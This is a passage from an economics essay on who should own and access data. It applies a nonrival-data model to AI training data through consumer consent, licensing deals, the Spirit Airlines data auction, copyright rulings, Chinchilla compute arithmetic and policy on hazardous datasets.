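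The search experiment shows how people behave when a choice is easy to make. Allcott and colleagues offered one group $10 to make Bing their default search engine for two days, and 81 percent agreed. Those who switched were then free to change back, but 46 percent of them were still using Bing two months later. Of those who kept it, 38 percent said they preferred it and 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or been too lazy. The researchers estimate that the effort of switching is worth less than a cent, but that 34 percent of users never pay attention to the choice. A payment of $1 was enough to raise Bing's share among Google users to 31 percent for two weeks.

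Changing a search engine differs from selling a medical record, but the figure allows a rough test of consumer ownership. If 34 percent of people never sell any data and the rest sell as much as before, the sharing rate falls from 0.49 to about 0.32. By the earlier formulas, output drops by a little under 3 percent. Greater privacy offsets some of that loss, and welfare is about 0.98 of the best outcome, still above the 0.925 under firm ownership. Consumer ownership would therefore still yield higher welfare than firm ownership with inattention on this scale, provided the law treated silence as a refusal. If the law treated silence as consent, inattentive people would share everything, whatever they thought about privacy.

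Open banking comes closer to a real trial of consumer control. It lets customers tell their bank to share their transaction records with other companies, usually without payment. Babina and co-authors find that investment in new financial technology companies increases after governments adopt open banking, which fits the argument that data held by established firms keeps competitors out.

Borrowers do not always gain when new lenders enter the market. He, Huang and Zhou study a bank that competes with a new lender whose software is better at judging risk. If the new lender also gets the bank's records, it can become so much better informed that the bank mostly wins the borrowers its rival has turned down. The bank then competes less aggressively, and the new lender can charge more. Borrowers may refuse to share their records, but lenders can take a refusal as a sign of bad credit. All borrowers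 can end up paying more than before, even though each controls their own data.

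## How to apply the argument to AI training data and compute

AI developers train models on web pages, licensed archives, users' conversations and material they pay experts to write. Jones and Tonetti's economic model fits some of these much better than others. A reader can judge a particular dataset by first identifying who holds it, then comparing the possible access rules, checking whether data or computing power is the limiting factor, and considering whether wide use would be dangerous.

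### Step 1: Identify who holds the data and what they fear

Records of users' conversations are the training data closest to what Jones and Tonetti model. A chatbot company collects these records as a by-product of its service, and it has a reason to hoard them because competitors could use them to learn what people ask and which answers satisfy people. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, call this collection an implicit exchange, because users get a free or cheap service and give up rights to their data under its terms. If users owned the records, they could sell them to several labs, much as consumers do in Jones and Tonetti's model.

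Public web text is different because its authors wrote it on purpose, often to attract readers. Unlike consumers, they have a market position to defend. A newspaper may fear losing visitors to a chatbot that answers questions using its articles. Giving authors ownership would therefore leave them with a reason to withhold their work.

Licensed archives often belong to a company that did not create the contents. Google pays Reddit, a discussion site, about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, put Reddit's data licences at $203 million by early 2024, and its users received none of it. Reddit risks less by selling to an AI lab than to a rival discussion site.

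An archive's owner risks more when it licenses its data to a direct competitor. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, refused a licence to Ross Intelligence, a start-up building a rival legal search tool. This refusal was hoarding in Jones and Tonetti's sense. Ross then trained its tool on material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment, and Thomson Reuters won the court case that followed.

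Commissioned expert work does not exist until somebody pays for it. Mercor, a company that hires specialists to produce training material for AI labs, had revenue of about $450 million a year in 2025, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. If every lab could demand a free copy, each would wait for another to commission the work. Jones and Tonetti's case for wide use is therefore weakest for commissioned work and strongest for data that already exists.

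### A worked case: Spirit Airlines

Spirit Airlines, an American budget carrier, stopped flying in May 2026 and auctioned its company records in August. PPC Land's *Google wins bankrupt Spirit Airlines data for 10 million* (2026) describes the court filing, which lists Google's bid of $10 million and Mercor's backup bid of $7.5 million. The lot included 100 million emails, 500 million Teams records, about 30 million lines of code, and years of pricing and maintenance data. It excluded customer profiles, but the August schedule listed 190 million booking records, with identifying details to be removed.

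The sale was exclusive in the sense relevant to the model. Under the August agreement, Spirit could not sell the same records to anyone else and could keep copies only to wind down its business or comply with the law. Google could pass the records on to recipients who accepted the same privacy terms. The later changes that news outlets reported concern privacy, not exclusivity.

Spirit had no market left to defend, so it lacked the fear that makes firms hoard data in the model. Such a firm should sell to every willing buyer. Spirit sold to only one because it was auctioning exclusive rights, which can be worth more to a buyer than a copy its competitors also have. Its promise of exclusivity was also unusually easy to believe, since a company that is closing down has little chance to sell the data again.

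Selling the Spirit Airlines data exclusively may have reduced both the airline's revenue and the number of companies that could use the records. ITPro's *Google just spent $10 million in an auction for Spirit Airlines data* reports that bidding started at around $5 million and that a third, unnamed bidder took part. If each of the three had paid $3.5 million for a non-exclusive copy, the airline would have collected $10.5 million and all three could have used the records. Nobody knows whether they would have paid that much, because the bids were for exclusive rights. A bankrupt seller may also prefer one certain sale to three negotiations.

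The sale would move the data from an owner with nothing to fear from competitors to one with many. Google could still share the data but, judging by the model, it would share less than is best for society.

The people whose privacy is most at stake are Spirit's former employees, not the consumers in Jones and Tonetti's model, and the payment goes to the bankrupt company rather than to those who wrote the emails. Constantin (2026) points out in *Spirit Airlines data* that the August agreement let Google choose the firm that would remove identifying details, and required that firm to keep related records linked. For example, a mechanic who appears in a shift record, a repair ticket and an email would have the same code in all three. The links let an AI model learn how work moves through a company, but anyone who recognises the mechanic in one record can follow them through the others.

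Google agreed to stricter terms after the flight attendants' union objected. Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*, reports that the terms exclude medical data, drug test results, disciplinary records and identification documents. An independent assessor, chosen with the union, must review the data. Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Google Wins $10 Million Bid for Spirit Airlines Data* (2026) reported the next day that nobody had yet confirmed the transfer, and that the court's privacy ombudsman had assessed the risks to customers but not to employees. The employees won protection by bargaining together, which consumers in the model never do.

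### Step 2: Compare the access rules

An exclusive sale is one of four main ways to give AI developers access to data.

| Access rule | Who can use the data | Who pays | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free use under a copyright exception | Any lab that can obtain a copy | Nobody pays the author | Depends on privacy law, since copyright does little to protect it |
| Non-exclusive licence | Every lab that can afford it | Each lab pays the holder, who may or may not pay creators | Contracts can set limits, but there are more copies to police |
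| Exclusive licence or sale | One lab and anyone it chooses to supply | One lab pays the holder | Fewer copies, with one buyer to hold to the terms |
| Shared public dataset | Everyone | Governments, charities or volunteers | Almost no control after release |

American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", which depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the original. In June 2025, two federal district judges in California ruled for the developers on AI training, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) stresses that each ruling depended on the facts of its case. The *Bartz* judge treated Anthropic's library of pirated books as a separate matter, and the company later settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book.

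On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit upheld the decision against Ross in the Thomson Reuters case. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports that this was the first American appeals court ruling on AI training and fair use. The court stressed that the case was not about generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expected others to test its reasoning in generative AI cases almost at once.

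Reactions to the ruling were divided. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) argued for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, that the ruling's fair use analysis should worry generative AI defendants. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the ruling a disservice to fair use. In early November, Williams (2026) still described the question as unsettled in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

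In the model, society loses little when a rival takes a firm's customers, so the planner ignores the firm's loss. In a fair use case, a judge counts harm to the owner's market against the copier, because copyright is meant to pay for new work. The model leaves out the cost of producing new work, since its data is a byproduct of purchases. Its reasoning favours Ross when the archive already exists, but copyright's reasoning is stronger for headnotes that editors have yet to write.

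EU copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Commercial users can rely on it unless the rights holder opts out. The first generative AI case to reach the EU's highest court concerns a Hungarian publisher, Like Company, and Google's Gemini chatbot. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), which advises the court on the case, concludes that training involves copying but that the exception does not unreasonably prejudice rights holders.

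That conclusion may not settle anything soon, because an opinion does not bind the court. Szpunar also advised the court to reject the training questions as hypothetical, since there was no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. However, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he thinks a chatbot can in some circumstances infringe publishers' rights when it retrieves current articles to answer a question. A publisher that fears losing readers may care more about that use than about training.

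Website owners can also exclude AI developers without going to court. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined websites' instructions to automated visitors. Within about a year, more than 28 percent of the most important and actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used collection of web text, had become fully off limits. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a system that charges crawlers for each visit. These barriers hurt newcomers most, because labs that copied the pages earlier still have their copies. Free use can therefore reduce the data available to later labs.

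Most of the licences that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list are non-exclusive. HarperCollins, for instance, licensed books to Microsoft for $5,000 each and split the money equally with the authors. But only 7 of the 24 deals in the list pay the original creators. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute this to the cost of dealing with individuals, whose works are too small a purchase for a large lab to negotiate over.

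Jia and colleagues reach a similar result with 73 public deals. Only six of the deals mention sharing revenue with creators, and they could find a price for only 16. OpenAI was the buyer in 24, a disproportionate share of licences that any lab could in principle buy. A price that OpenAI can easily afford may still exclude a university, even though supplying the university with the data would cost almost nothing.

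**Shared public datasets.** The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures, and Common Crawl, a free copy of much of the web, give every developer the same starting point. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas add that such collections limit what private sellers can charge. Some shared datasets also avoid relying on unsettled law. The Common Pile, which Kandpal and colleagues released in 2025, contains eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. Two models trained on it performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing. Those Llama models were old by then, so the result shows that open text can support a useful model but not necessarily the best one.

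### Step 3: Ask whether data or compute is the limit

Training also needs compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Compute is rival because two training runs cannot use the same chip for the same hour. Jones and Tonetti's output equation leaves out compute, so a given increase in data raises a firm's output by the same percentage no matter how few chips it has.

A rule from 2022 shows why this matters. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models to find the best way to spend a fixed amount of compute. Their result, known as the Chinchilla rule after the model they built with it, is now history rather than a guide to current practice. It recommends about 20 tokens of text for each parameter, where a token is a word or part of a word and a parameter is one of the numbers that training adjusts. Training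 takes roughly

C = 6 × N × D

operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Setting N to D/20 gives C = 0.3D², or

D = √(C/0.3)

Suppose a large lab can afford 10^25 operations and a small lab 10^23.

| | Compute | Suitable text | Suitable model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab | 10^25 operations | 5.8 trillion tokens | 289 billion parameters |
| Small lab | 10^23 operations | 0.58 trillion tokens | 29 billion parameters |

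A lab with a hundred times the compute needs only ten times as much text. If a small lab and one with a hundred times its compute each start with 0.58 trillion tokens, and both gain access to a shared corpus of 5.8 trillion, the small lab already had about as much text as it could use well. To train on the whole corpus with the same compute, it would have to make its model a tenth of the size.

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted an equation for loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. By that equation, the shared corpus would lower the large lab's loss from about 1.92 to 1.85, but would lower the small lab's by less than 0.01, even if the small lab trained on the best amount of text. Sharing text would therefore widen the gap between them.

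The large lab can partly make up for the lack of shared text by training on its own text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that up to four passes over the same data worked almost as well as new data. In the example, this would give the large lab about three quarters of the gain from the shared corpus without any sharing. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (2025), Kim and colleagues assumed that text was scarce and compute unlimited. They constrained their models more strongly to prevent memorisation and combined the predictions of several models. From small experiments with 200 million tokens, they estimated that these methods could match a standard approach trained on about five times as much data. A lab with plenty of chips therefore needs other people's text less than the Chinchilla rule implies.

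A small lab might also want far more text than the rule suggests. Developers often train a small model on extra text because a small model takes less compute to run. Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per parameter. The example also considers only the quantity of text. A small lab that adapts an existing model to radiology needs relatively little compute, and a shared archive of labelled scans could help it far more than another trillion tokens of web pages.

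Evidence from ordinary businesses supports the idea that data and compute work together. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Demirer and colleagues used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to study the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. After the law took effect, European firms stored 26 percent less data and used 15 percent less computing than comparable American firms. The researchers estimate that the law acted like a 20 percent rise in the cost of data. If compute were a good replacement for data, firms would have used more of it to make up for the loss.

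Demirer and colleagues conclude that data and computing are strong complements, meaning each is worth much less without the other. Most of the firms they studied were not training large AI models, so the strength of this relationship may be different for AI training. But if data and computing are complements there too, a policy that opens up data without widening access to chips will mainly help firms that already have chips.

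### Step 4: Ask whether wide use would be dangerous

Unlike a chip, a file can be copied, so a government that tries to take one back cannot be sure of getting every copy. In December 2023, the German non-profit LAION withdrew a dataset of links to billions of images after Stanford researchers found suspected child abuse material among them. Anyone who had already downloaded the dataset could keep their copy.

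Nonrivalry multiplies the harm from data as well as the benefit. Suppose, using invented figures, that a set of virus experiments is worth $10,000 to each research group that uses it, and that each group has a one in a million chance of causing an accident that costs $1 billion. The expected harm is $1,000 per group, so sharing with a thousand vetted groups yields an expected net gain of $9 million. If publication also attracts users with a one in a thousand chance of causing the same harm, each adds an expected loss of $1 million, and ten of them would outweigh that gain. In this example, restricted access is better than both secrecy and publication.

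One proposal is to remove hazardous material before training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, and the filtering did not noticeably reduce their other abilities. The main weakness the researchers found is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

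Black and colleagues (2025) raise a further doubt about filtering training data. They studied Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, whose developers had left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Black and colleagues trained it further on sequences from 110 viruses that harm humans, and it became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. Evo 2 was still only modestly able to identify mutations that help the coronavirus evade immunity. Filtering by one developer gives limited protection when anyone else can download the missing data. Restrictions are therefore more likely to work for unpublished experimental results, though they would also slow down researchers who need those results to design vaccines.

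Because data is hard to contain, many writers on AI governance prefer to control compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), give four reasons: large data centres are easy to detect, governments can deny chips to particular users, officials can count chips and operations, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Denying chips to particular users depends on rivalry, since a chip sold to one lab is not available to another.

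The main objection is that compute is a poor measure of danger. Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly as methods improve. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. By the formula above, that took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the threshold. Adapting the finished model to 110 viruses takes far less compute. For specialised models like this, controlling the hazardous data may matter more than controlling the chips.
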